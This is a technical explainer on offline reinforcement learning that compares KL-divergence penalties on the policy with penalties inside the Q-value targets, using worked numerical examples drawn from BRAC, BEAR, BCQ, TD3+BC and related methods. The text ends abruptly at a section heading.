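# KL penalties on the policy and penalties on Q-values in offline reinforcement learning

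## Learning from a fixed dataset and the error it invites

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make sequences of decisions by scoring the results. Usually, the system acts, observes what follows, adjusts, and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the training algorithm instead receives a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, and has to produce a better way of deciding from that record alone. Hospitals, for example, hold years of treatment histories that an algorithm could learn from, but a half-trained program must not be allowed to treat patients, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

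A policy that improves on the one that collected the data must sometimes choose different actions, and the dataset has the fewest examples of those actions. Most offline methods respond with a penalty. They differ mainly in whether they penalize the policy for departing from the data or penalize the value estimates of actions that the data do not contain.

### Q-values and the two updates

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step, the environment is in a state s (a patient's condition) and the agent takes an action a (a drug at some dose). The environment then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Training aims to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t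 steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It obeys a recursion:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ], where s′ comes from the environment and a′ from π(·|s′).

An algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replace the left side with the right. Each replacement is called a Bellman backup. With a table containing one entry for every state-action pair and full knowledge of the environment, repeated backups converge to the true Q-values, because each one shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Building one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

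Most problems of interest have far too many states and actions for a table. A neural network called the critic therefore approximates the Q-values, and a second network, the actor, represents the policy. Actor-critic training alternates between them. The critic's update minimises the squared gap between its present output and the backed-up value:

L(Q) = E[ ( r + γ Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )² ], where (s, a, r, s′) is drawn from the dataset D and a′ is drawn from π(·|s′).

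Q_old is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the regression target from moving at every step. The actor's update then holds the critic fixed and maximises

J(π) = E[ Q(s, a) ], with s from D and a from π(·|s).

In the critic's loss, the action a in Q(s, a) comes from the dataset, but the next action a′ comes from the actor. In the actor's objective, the dataset supplies only the states, and the actions come from the actor.

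### How the error arises

Neither update requires that π collected the data. Algorithms with this property are off-policy, and in principle any of them can be made offline by filling D in advance and never adding to it. The behaviour policy, π_b, is the distribution over actions in each state that produced D. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines it as the conditional distribution of actions observed in the dataset, so the term still applies when several people or programs contributed data. The algorithm usually has samples from π_b but no formula for it.

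An action is out of distribution in a given state if the dataset rarely or never pairs it with that state. Training fits the critic only at dataset actions, so its output at an out-of-distribution action depends on how the network generalises. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They attribute it to missing data, too few samples to estimate which states follow an action, and a loss that weights each action by its frequency in the data rather than under the new policy.

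A wrong Q-value for an action missing from the dataset matters because the actor can select that action when the critic's target is computed. The target contains Q_old(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the actor, so as soon as the actor differs from π_b, the targets include values that training never fitted.

The actor's update makes this error much worse. Some extrapolated Q-values are too low and others too high, and maximising over them favours the ones that are too high. In the continuous-control datasets used in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the permitted maximum, but the actions that maximised the learned Q-values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. Layer normalisation, a rescaling inside the network that might have limited the extrapolation,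 did not change this.

Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. Suppose that in state s′ the data contain only action A, worth 10, while action B would be worth 2. The critic, never trained on B in s′, estimates its value at 15, so the actor switches to B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for every recorded transition into s′ becomes r + 0.99 × 15, or r + 14.85, although the correct target for a policy that chooses B is r + 1.98. The critic fits this wrong target at an action the data do contain, so its training loss is small and doesn't reveal the error. The next round of updates passes the error to states one step earlier. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which inflated targets raise the Q-values and the raised Q-values reinforce the policy's preference for the bad actions.

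Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation in a formula. They analyse Q-learning, in which the target uses the highest-valued next action in place of the actor's choice. Let ζ_k(s, a) be the total error of the critic after round k, measured against the optimal Q-values, and let δ_k(s, a) be the new error that round k introduces by failing to match its own target. Then

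ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′) ].

If the new error from each update never exceeded some δ at any state and action, the total error would settle at no more than δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ at γ = 0.99. Offline, no such δ is available because training never reduces the error at out-of-distribution actions.

During training, the backups evaluate the critic at recorded states, so only the actions can be out of distribution. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the trained policy runs and reaches states missing from the dataset. They can cause errors even in pure imitation learning. Levine and colleagues cite a result in which a learner given the optimal action at every recorded state still makes a number of mistakes that can grow with the square of the task's length. The growth is linear for a learner that can collect labels at the states it reaches itself.

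Online training corrects overestimates. If the critic's value for B is too high, the actor tries B and receives its low reward, the transition enters D, and the critic lowers its estimate within a few updates. Overestimating untried actions can also help by directing exploration towards them. Offline, the actor still shifts to B, but no new transition arrives to correct the estimate, so the error stays in the targets for the rest of the run.

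### The early evidence

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, on three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The first contained every transition that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million training steps with heavy exploration noise. The second contained a million transitions from a fully trained expert. The third was a growing buffer shared by two agents that trained side by side, only one of which acted in the environment.

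The two agents used the same algorithm and identical data, but only one of them acted in the environment, so only its choices affected the data. The agent that did not act performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. The agent trained on the noisy buffer also failed, despite the diversity of its data. Training on expert data failed too, because the actor soon switched from the expert's actions to others with inflated values, and the dataset had no examples of how badly those actions turn out.

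Kumar and colleagues found the same failure with SAC, a sturdier actor-critic method, which suggests that the cause was not only DDPG, which was fragile even online. When they trained SAC on expert data for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the policy's actual returns were negative while the critic's Q-values were large and positive. Adding data did not close the gap, which counts against ordinary overfitting as the explanation. The returns also tended to rise at first and then collapse as training went on, so good early returns may not last.

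Their most informative result is that an unmodified off-policy algorithm often did well on transitions from a completely random policy but did poorly on transitions from a near-optimal one. If demonstration quality were what mattered, the near-optimal data should have worked better. But a random policy tries every action, so no action is out of distribution. Random and expert datasets also differ in the states they visit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of action coverage, but the pattern is hard to explain without it.

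The failure also occurs outside continuous-action robotics, in tasks with only a few discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained existing algorithms on Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms did worse than an ordinary agent trained online and worse than the behaviour policy itself. But plain Q-learning on logged data can succeed. Levine and colleagues mention a robotic grasping system that learned effective strategies this way from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online training still improved it considerably. The severity of the failure depends on how much of the action space the data cover.

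Newer algorithms still have this problem. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) varied the weight of the penalty in TD3+BC, a standard method that penalises the actor for the squared distance between its actions and the recorded ones. They averaged scores over nine simulated locomotion tasks from the D4RL benchmark, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The mean score was 66.6 when the penalty was weighted at a third or more of the (normalised) critic term. It fell to 41.9 at weights between a twentieth and a third, and to 19.3 at weights from an eightieth to a twentieth, where two thirds of the combinations of task and weight scored below 20.

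### KL divergence and its two directions

A penalty on departure from the data needs a measure of departure. TD3+BC uses squared distance between actions. For policies that assign probabilities, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over all actions a.

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages the log-ratio of p to q over actions drawn from p, so the actions p favours count most. For a policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref, the literature calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says that the reverse KL discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, while the forward KL penalises the policy for giving too little probability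 to outputs the reference supports.

Two actions are enough to see it. Take the behaviour policy as the reference, and use natural logarithms.

| π_b (A, B) | π (A, B) | Reverse, KL(π‖π_b) | Forward, KL(π_b‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

When the data contain action B one time in a hundred and action A otherwise, and the policy plays each half the time, the reverse KL is 0.5 log(0.50/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.50/0.01) = 1.61. Only the term for B is positive. The forward KL is only 0.64 because it weights B by its 1% share of the data. Swapping the two distributions swaps these values. The reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy plays an action that the data never contain, and the forward KL becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability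 to an action that the data do contain. *TMPO* (2026) notes that an option with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to the reverse KL, so a policy can settle on one option among many without adding a term for each one it drops.

Extrapolation error is a danger at actions that π takes and π_b does not. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_b), is the direction that penalises those actions, so offline methods that penalise the actor mostly use it. Imitation learning by maximum likelihood on recorded actions minimises the forward KL, KL(π_b‖π), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies as the objective of supervised fine-tuning in language models.

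The reverse KL is an imperfect measure of the risk of extrapolation error. In the table's last row, the data cover A and B equally well, so always choosing A involves no extrapolation, yet the reverse KL is still 0.69. With n equally likely actions, the penalty for always choosing the same one is log n. Levine and colleagues use this case to argue that KL is not in general the ideal constraint, because an unconstrained algorithm can learn well from random data, while a tight KL limit would keep the policy close to random.

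An algorithm can restrain the actor by subtracting α KL(π‖π_ref) from J(π), where α sets the strength of the penalty. It can also subtract the divergence from the critic's targets, so that future departures from π_ref lower present Q-values. Wu and colleagues compare the two methods. Alternatively, an algorithm can lower the critic's estimates for actions outside the data, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) do in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, so that the actor does not learn to choose actions because their values are overestimated.

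## The case for a KL penalty on the actor

An actor that picks only actions the data contain keeps extrapolation error out of the critic's targets, so the critic's loss can be left alone. The critic's outputs then remain ordinary estimates of return, and an existing algorithm needs little change. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that adding one term to the policy update of TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, was enough to match the best offline methods of the time. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also provides some evidence that methods with policy constraints carry over better from one benchmark collection to another than methods that lower the critic's values.

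With a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy, the actor maximises

J(π) = E[ Q(s, a) ] − α E[ KL(π(·|s)‖π_b(·|s)) ], with s from D and a from π(·|s).

The KL penalty is older than offline reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues call it KL control and trace it through work by Kakade, Peters, Schulman and others from 2002 onwards. In much of that work, the reference was the policy's previous version, so the KL term kept each update small. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used it offline to train dialogue systems, including the KL term in the Q-values.

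### The policy that maximises the objective

For a fixed critic the best policy has a closed form. Define

π*(a|s) = π_b(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/α ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_b(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/α ), summed over all actions a.

The normaliser Z(s), also called the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(s, a) = α log( π*(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ) + α log Z(s). Putting this into the objective at a single state, the π_b terms cancel and leave

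E[ Q(s, a) ] − α KL(π‖π_b) = α log Z(s) − α KL(π‖π*).

Z(s) does not depend on π, and the last KL term is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is α log Z(s). *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) credits the solution to papers from 2004 and 2008. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

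Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels against Z(s). An algorithm can therefore use the advantage instead, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average Q-value under the policy. The scale of the Q-values does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving α. A coefficient that suits one task may thus be far too weak or too strong for another.

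As α goes to infinity, exp(Q/α) approaches 1 for every action and π* approaches the behaviour policy π_b. As α goes to zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-valued action among those that π_b takes with nonzero probability. An action that π_b never takes has zero probability under π* at every α.

Actions that appear only rarely in the data are harder to handle. In the earlier example, action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 2, but the critic's estimate for B is 15. Suppose now that B makes up 1% of the data in that state.

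| α | Probability of B under π* | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 9.87 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 9.79 |
| 2 | 11% | 9.12 |
| 1 | 60% | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2.04 |

B overtakes A once its apparent lead of 5 exceeds α log 99, which happens when α falls below about 1.09. Around that point, a modest decrease in α turns a nearly harmless policy into a bad one.

### BRAC, a way of sorting the methods

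By 2019 several offline algorithms restrained the actor, but they differed from one another in many details at once. Wu and colleagues built a common framework, behaviour regularised actor critic (BRAC), that lets researchers change one detail at a time. To specify a method in BRAC, a researcher chooses a measure of divergence, a constant or adaptive penalty coefficient, and whether the penalty applies to the actor's objective alone (an actor-only penalty) or to the critic's targets as well (a value penalty).

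BEAR, the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, and BCQ, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, both fit, as does the later TD3+BC.

| Method | Measure of divergence | Coefficient | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL control for dialogue | KL | Constant | Q-values |
| BEAR | Maximum mean discrepancy | Adapts to meet a threshold | Actor only |
| BCQ | None | None | Form of the policy |
| TD3+BC | Squared distance between actions | Constant | Actor only |

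Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of samples. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, so it doesn't need a formula for the probability distribution that either set was drawn from.

Wu and colleagues compared MMD, two ways of estimating the KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million transitions for each robot. None was consistently better than the others. Tuning mattered more than the choice of divergence, and KL looked worse than it was when they reused the settings that suited MMD. Moving the penalty into the critic's targets gave a slight gain in most cases.

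### Ways to impose the penalty

The most direct way to compute the penalty is to estimate the KL divergence by sampling. A separate network is trained on the dataset by maximum likelihood to approximate the behavior policy π_b. The estimate is the average of log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s) over actions sampled from the actor. Because this cloned network is used in place of π_b, any error in it also affects the estimate.

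A second formula avoids the clone:

The KL divergence of the policy π from the behavior policy π_b equals the maximum, over all positive functions h, of E_π[log h(s, a)] − E_{π_b}[h(s, a)] + 1.

The best h is the ratio π/π_b, and substituting it gives back the KL divergence. A network called a discriminator can learn h, and the average under π_b can be estimated from recorded actions alone. Training is less stable, though, because the discriminator's updates raise the expression while the actor's updates lower it. Wu and colleagues ran three discriminator updates for every training iteration and still found this form more sensitive to its settings than the sampled form.

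Either estimate can also serve as a hard limit. The designer chooses a threshold ε, and the algorithm treats α as a Lagrange multiplier in

E[ Q(s, a) ] + α ( ε − KL(π‖π_b) ).

It raises α when the divergence exceeds ε and lowers α when the divergence is below ε. For a given critic, the solution is the same tilted policy as before, with ε determining α.

BEAR adapts its coefficient α in this way, using MMD in place of KL. When Wu and colleagues ran it with the recommended threshold ε, α rose throughout training. The policy was almost never within the limit, so BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty rather than solving a constrained problem. When they then tuned ε for the adaptive version and α for a constant version, the constant α performed slightly but consistently better.

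That result holds for people who can tune α. Wu and colleagues picked the best settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a purely offline user cannot do. They also found that the learned Q-values were a poor guide to which run was best.

#### Weighted behaviour cloning

The closed form suggests another route, which is to compute what π* would be and train the actor to imitate it. Minimising the forward divergence KL(π*‖π) means maximising the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. Because π* is π_b times a weight, recorded actions can take the place of those draws:

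maximise E[ exp( A(s, a)/α ) log π(a|s) ], with (s, a) from D.

This is ordinary imitation learning with more weight on better actions. It needs neither a behaviour model nor a discriminator. As α grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into plain behaviour cloning.

Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC* that weighted cloning needs no behaviour model because of the direction in which it takes the KL divergence. The direct penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), as the rearranged objective above shows. The two methods agree if the actor can represent π* exactly, but they can differ if it can't. For example, if the actor is a single bell curve and the good actions form two clusters, weighted cloning spreads the policy over both clusters, while the direct penalty tends to settle on one.

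Strictly speaking, the weight should be divided by Z(s). *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) omits Z(s) because it is hard to compute from recorded actions alone, and relies on subtracting V(s) as an approximate correction. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt remove it exactly by comparing two actions in the same state, since log Z(s) is the same for both and cancels in the difference. They borrowed this technique from methods that fine-tune language models on human preferences.

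Algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), or AWR, fits a value function by regression and compares it with the returns that followed each recorded action. AWAC and critic regularised regression (CRR) instead use a bootstrapped critic for the current policy. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this can matter with a choice between two arms. The first gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the second always gives 0.9, and two thirds of the data come from the first. With weights based on recorded returns, the total weight is proportional to exp(1/α) + 1 on the first arm and exp(0.9/α) on the second. The first total is larger at every α, so AWR always gives the worse arm a higher probability. Lucky pulls get large weights because their returns are not averaged with those of unlucky pulls. A correct critic would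 value the arms at 0.5 and 0.9, and the weighted policy would then choose the second arm more often for any α below about 0.58.

CRR also has a binary version, which copies a recorded action only if its estimated advantage is positive. When the trained policy runs, CRR can apply the tilt a second time by sampling several actions from the policy and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

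In AWAC and CRR, the critic's targets still use actions sampled from the actor, so weighted cloning alone does not guarantee that those actions resemble the ones in the dataset. Large departures are unlikely, however, because the actor is trained only on recorded actions.

#### The squared-error version

TD3's actor outputs one action per state and not a distribution, so it has no log-probabilities from which to compute a KL divergence. TD3+BC uses squared error in its place. In the notation of *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), which puts the coefficient on the cloning term, the actor maximises

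E[ Q(s, π(s)) − α ( π(s) − a )² ], with (s, a) from D.

Substituting squared error for the KL penalty is reasonable because the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². TD3+BC also divides the Q-values by their average absolute value, so that a given α has roughly the same effect in tasks with different reward scales. TD3 already takes the smaller of two critic estimates, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reduces overestimation before the cloning term has any effect.

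A squared-error penalty can pull the policy towards an action that nobody in the dataset took. *SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proves that penalising the squared distance to each recorded action is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising the squared distance to the average recorded action. If half the drivers in a dataset steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average is straight ahead. A KL penalty with an accurate behaviour model would penalise driving straight ahead heavily.

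### Matching the distribution or staying within its support

A KL penalty restricts the policy more than is necessary to avoid extrapolation. As shown earlier, a policy that always repeats one of n equally common actions has a KL divergence of log n from π_b, even though that action is well represented in the data. A looser rule is to keep the policy within the support of π_b, the set of actions to which π_b gives positive probability (in practice, more than some small threshold). *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the support constraint as the least restrictive option, since the data offer no reliable way to judge actions outside the support.

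BCQ uses the form of the policy to keep its actions roughly within the support of the data. A generative model learns to produce actions like those in the data. For each state it proposes N candidates, a second network may shift each one by a small bounded amount, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The model is less likely to propose actions that are rare in the data, but BCQ does not penalize them further. BEAR uses an explicit measure of divergence, sampled MMD, which Kumar and colleagues chose because they thought it better to keep the policy within the support of the data than to make its action distribution similar to the data's.

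Wu and colleagues found no evidence for that preference. KL did as well as MMD, and versions of KL and Wasserstein distance designed for support matching brought no clear benefit in a brief trial. They attribute this to noise in the behaviour policy, which mostly varies the states the robot reaches and has less effect on the variety of actions within each state. When actions vary little within a state, matching the support is nearly the same as matching the distribution. Their test therefore provides little evidence about datasets in which several quite different actions are common in the same state, and they expected the distinction to matter more in problems with few states or only one decision.

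A formula in Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, connects the options. It raises the behaviour policy to a power k:

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s)^k exp( Q(s, a)/α ).

At k = 1 this is the KL solution. At k = 0 the policy depends on the support of π_b but not on its frequencies, so two recorded actions with equal Q-values get equal probability even if one is 99 times as common. At large k the critic hardly matters and the policy copies the most common actions. Han and colleagues train the policy by weighted cloning, where moving to k = 0 means dividing each weight by π_b(a|s). This makes the weights on rare actions large and requires a good estimate of π_b.

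### The objection from poor data

The usual complaint about a KL penalty is that it holds the policy near whatever produced the data, including when that was bad. Mao and colleagues give a formal version. Let η(π) be the expected return of π and let rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If KL(π‖π_b) is at most 2ε, then

η(π) ≤ η(π_b) + 2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)².

The bound depends on the average quality of the behaviour policy, so a few excellent trajectories in a poor dataset do not raise it much. The paper also classes the critic penalty of conservative Q-learning as an indirect constraint of the same type, so by that classification the objection applies to critic penalties as well as actor penalties.

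The lemma establishes the direction of the effect, but its bound is too loose to estimate the size. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 R_max, while the second term of the bound is 20,000 R_max √ε. The bound therefore allows any return unless the permitted KL divergence is below about 0.00005.

Suppose that in the two-action example the critic is right and B really is worth 15. The probabilities in the table stay the same, because π* depends only on the critic's estimates and on how common each action is. An α of 5 therefore suppresses this rare action just as much when its lead of 5 is real as when the lead is the critic's error.

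As Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on cloning in TD3+BC from its standard value, the trained policy moved steadily further from the data. Its score first improved and then declined. The standard penalty was too strong for the best result, but training became unstable when they weakened it too much.

The case for a KL penalty depends partly on what happens after offline training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the field's caution to the assumption that the offline policy will be deployed without further training. If the agent will go on learning online, it can correct some mistakes, and a tight constraint has a larger downside. Nair and colleagues found that BEAR started well on HalfCheetah but improved very slowly once it could collect new data. Loosening BEAR's constraint did not solve the problem, since performance then dipped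 at the start of online training.

For purely offline use, researchers have looked for ways to loosen the penalty selectively. *Improving TD3-BC* lowers the weight on the cloning term in a refinement stage after normal training. Liu and colleagues instead move the reference policy, π_ref, which starts as a policy from an existing constrained method and then follows a slow moving average of the policies learned since. They prove that π_ref improves almost monotonically, and report the largest gains on datasets without expert behaviour. The penalty still keeps each step small, but it no longer limits how far the policy ends up from π_b, so more depends on the critic being accurate throughout training.

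Other methods learn the coefficient. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on TD3+BC and alternates between updating the actor with the current balance between Q-values and cloning and adjusting that balance based on the result. The adjustment penalizes sudden rises in the Q-values and large changes in the cloning loss. With one configuration for 39 datasets, the method outperformed others that used separate settings for each dataset. Han and colleagues adapt the exponent k with a Lagrange multiplier, which tightens the constraint when the policy's actions become too unlikely under the estimated π_b. In their runs, the constraint typically strengthened early, when the critic was least reliable, and then weakened.

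These results may not contradict BRAC's finding that a constant α is slightly better, because the comparisons differ. Wu and colleagues tuned the constant for each robot, whereas Tan and colleagues tested how well a single configuration does across many datasets, which is closer to an offline user's situation. The failure of BEAR's multiplier is also weak evidence against adaptation in general, because the multiplier was adjusted to meet a threshold that the policy hardly ever met.

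Mao and colleagues vary the constraint from one data point to the next. Their algorithm lets the critic's target use any action within a radius of ε exp(−c A(s, a)) around a recorded action a, where A(s, a) is the advantage and c is a positive constant. The radius is small around an action with a high advantage, because there is little to gain by searching and extrapolation is a risk. It is larger around a poor action, so the search can move away from it. The advantage estimates come from recorded actions, where the critic is most reliable, and they only need to separate good actions from bad ones roughly.

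With enough samples, these neighbourhoods together provably approximate the support of π_b without any model of it. The number of samples required at a given state grows as (2/ε)^d, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six action dimensions, halving the radius ε multiplies the requirement by about 64. In continuous control, a dataset usually contains each exact state only once, so in practice the search covers only actions near the single recorded one and cannot find a better action far from it.

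## Charging the KL term inside the value estimate

An actor-only penalty subtracts the KL divergence only at the current state. The critic estimates the return from later steps but leaves out their divergence. A Q-value can therefore be high because of a plan that departs heavily from the data two or three steps ahead, and the actor starts on that plan without any penalty for those later departures. Subtracting the KL term in the critic's targets as well includes the later penalties in the Q-value, so they affect the actor's current choice.

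### Two meanings of "value penalty"

Wu and colleagues call this second placement a value penalty. The similar term "value regularization" can mean something else. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which pushes down Q-values at unseen actions, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) uses it for both CQL and divergence penalties.

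The KL value penalty and CQL change different parts of the critic's loss. The KL value penalty changes only the regression target at recorded state-action pairs, so nothing lowers the critic's output at an unseen action. If the critic values action B in state s′ at 15 when B is really worth 2, the estimate stays at 15. The penalty lowers the value of the recorded transitions that lead into s′, because the actor would depart from the data there. CQL adds a term to the loss that lowers the estimate for B itself.

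### The penalised value and the soft Bellman equation

With a KL value penalty, the value of a state under π is the expected sum of rewards minus divergences:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t − α KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_b(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over all steps t from 0, starting in s.

The critic's loss becomes

L(Q) = E[ ( r + γ ( Q_old(s′, a′) − α KL(π(·|s′)‖π_b(·|s′)) ) − Q(s, a) )² ].

The actor's objective has the same form as before. Setting α to zero only in the critic's loss recovers the version that penalises only the actor. Wu and colleagues note that replacing the sampled divergence with log π(a′|s′) turns this version of BRAC into the online algorithm SAC, which penalises the policy for being predictable rather than for departing from the data.

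Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, set out the theory for any fixed reference policy π_ref. Their Q-value leaves out the KL term in the present state, since that term is the same whichever action the policy happens to draw. It follows that

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) ] − α KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)), with a from π.

The right-hand side is the actor's objective at state s. It subtracts the penalty for the current departure, and the Q-values already include the penalties for later ones, so each departure counts once. The actor and critic are then trained towards the same penalised return. Penalising only the actor generally maximises neither the penalised return nor the unpenalised one.

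For fixed Q-values, the exponentially tilted policy maximises the actor's objective, with α log Z(s) as the maximum. Substituting that maximum for V gives the soft Bellman equation:

The value of a state is V(s) = α log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

As α goes to zero, V approaches the highest Q-value among the actions that π_ref takes, and *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) notes that the problem becomes ordinary optimal control. As α grows, V approaches the average Q-value under π_ref. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same recursion for fixed-length tasks. An algorithm can compute the sum directly when there are only a few discrete actions. The sum becomes an integral when actions are continuous, so BRAC estimates the target by drawing a′ from the current actor.

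The equation can also be written as V(s) = α log Σ exp( ( Q(s, a) − α log(1/π_ref(a|s)) )/α ). An action with probability p under the reference policy counts toward the value as if its Q-value were lower by α log(1/p). *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) likewise lists −log π_b(a|s) as the per-action penalty in BRAC with KL.

In the example of action B, suppose B makes up 1% of the data in s′, action A makes up the rest and is worth 10, and α is 1. The KL penalty on B is log 100, or 4.6, so its inflated estimate of 15 counts as 10.4. The soft value of s′ is then 10.9. If the KL term were applied only to the actor, the critic would use 13.0. The true value of the tilted policy is 5.2, so the KL term removes a little over a quarter of the overestimate, and the rest still passes back to earlier states. How much it removes depends on α and on how the policy differs from the data, not on how wrong the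 critic is.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that without a discount (γ = 1), the state-by-state divergences sum to a single KL divergence between whole trajectories. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar decomposition within one decision. Its policies build each action by removing noise in many small steps, and its penalty sums the KL over those steps. This sum is easier to compute than the KL between finished actions, and the paper proves that the optimal policy is the same with either penalty.

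### A two-step example

Suppose α = 0.5 and there is no discounting. From the start, action L leads to a second state, where a good action with reward 1 makes up 10% of the actions in the data and the rest earn 0. Action R leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.3 with no further choices, so the policy can't depart from the data after taking R.

In the second state, the tilted policy weights the good action by 0.1 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.739 and the rest by 0.9, so it takes the good action with probability 0.739/1.639 = 0.451. An actor-only critic uses the expected reward, also 0.451, as the value of L. This is higher than 0.3, so the actor favors L.

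Going from 10% to 45% has a KL divergence of

0.451 log(0.451/0.1) + 0.549 log(0.549/0.9) = 0.408,

and multiplying by α gives a charge of 0.204. The penalised critic therefore values L at 0.451 − 0.204 = 0.247, which is also what the soft Bellman equation gives as 0.5 log 1.639. Now R is ahead. If the data take L and R equally often at the start, the probability of L under the tilted policy falls from 57% to 47%.

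| α | Value of L, actor-only | KL charge | Value of L, KL value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.204 | 0.247 |
| 0.3 | 0.757 | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.392 | 0.551 |

The two critics rank L and R differently only when α lies between about 0.40 and 0.74. Both rank L higher below that range and R higher above it.

Which of them is right depends on whether the reward of 1 is real. If it is, L earns 0.451 on average under this policy, and the penalised critic gives up a third of the available return with no benefit. If the critic has overestimated the good action and its true reward is below about 0.67, R is the better choice. A KL term contains no information about which case holds. It favours routes where the policy can do well while acting much as the data did, which is worth the lost return only if the critic's errors tend to be larger elsewhere.

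The penalties add up over a longer task. If the policy diverged this much in every future state, then at γ = 0.99 the penalty would lower each Q-value by about 20. Lowering the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount does not change the tilted policy, but the critic network still has to fit Q-values that include the full reduction.

### BRAC's comparison of the two placements

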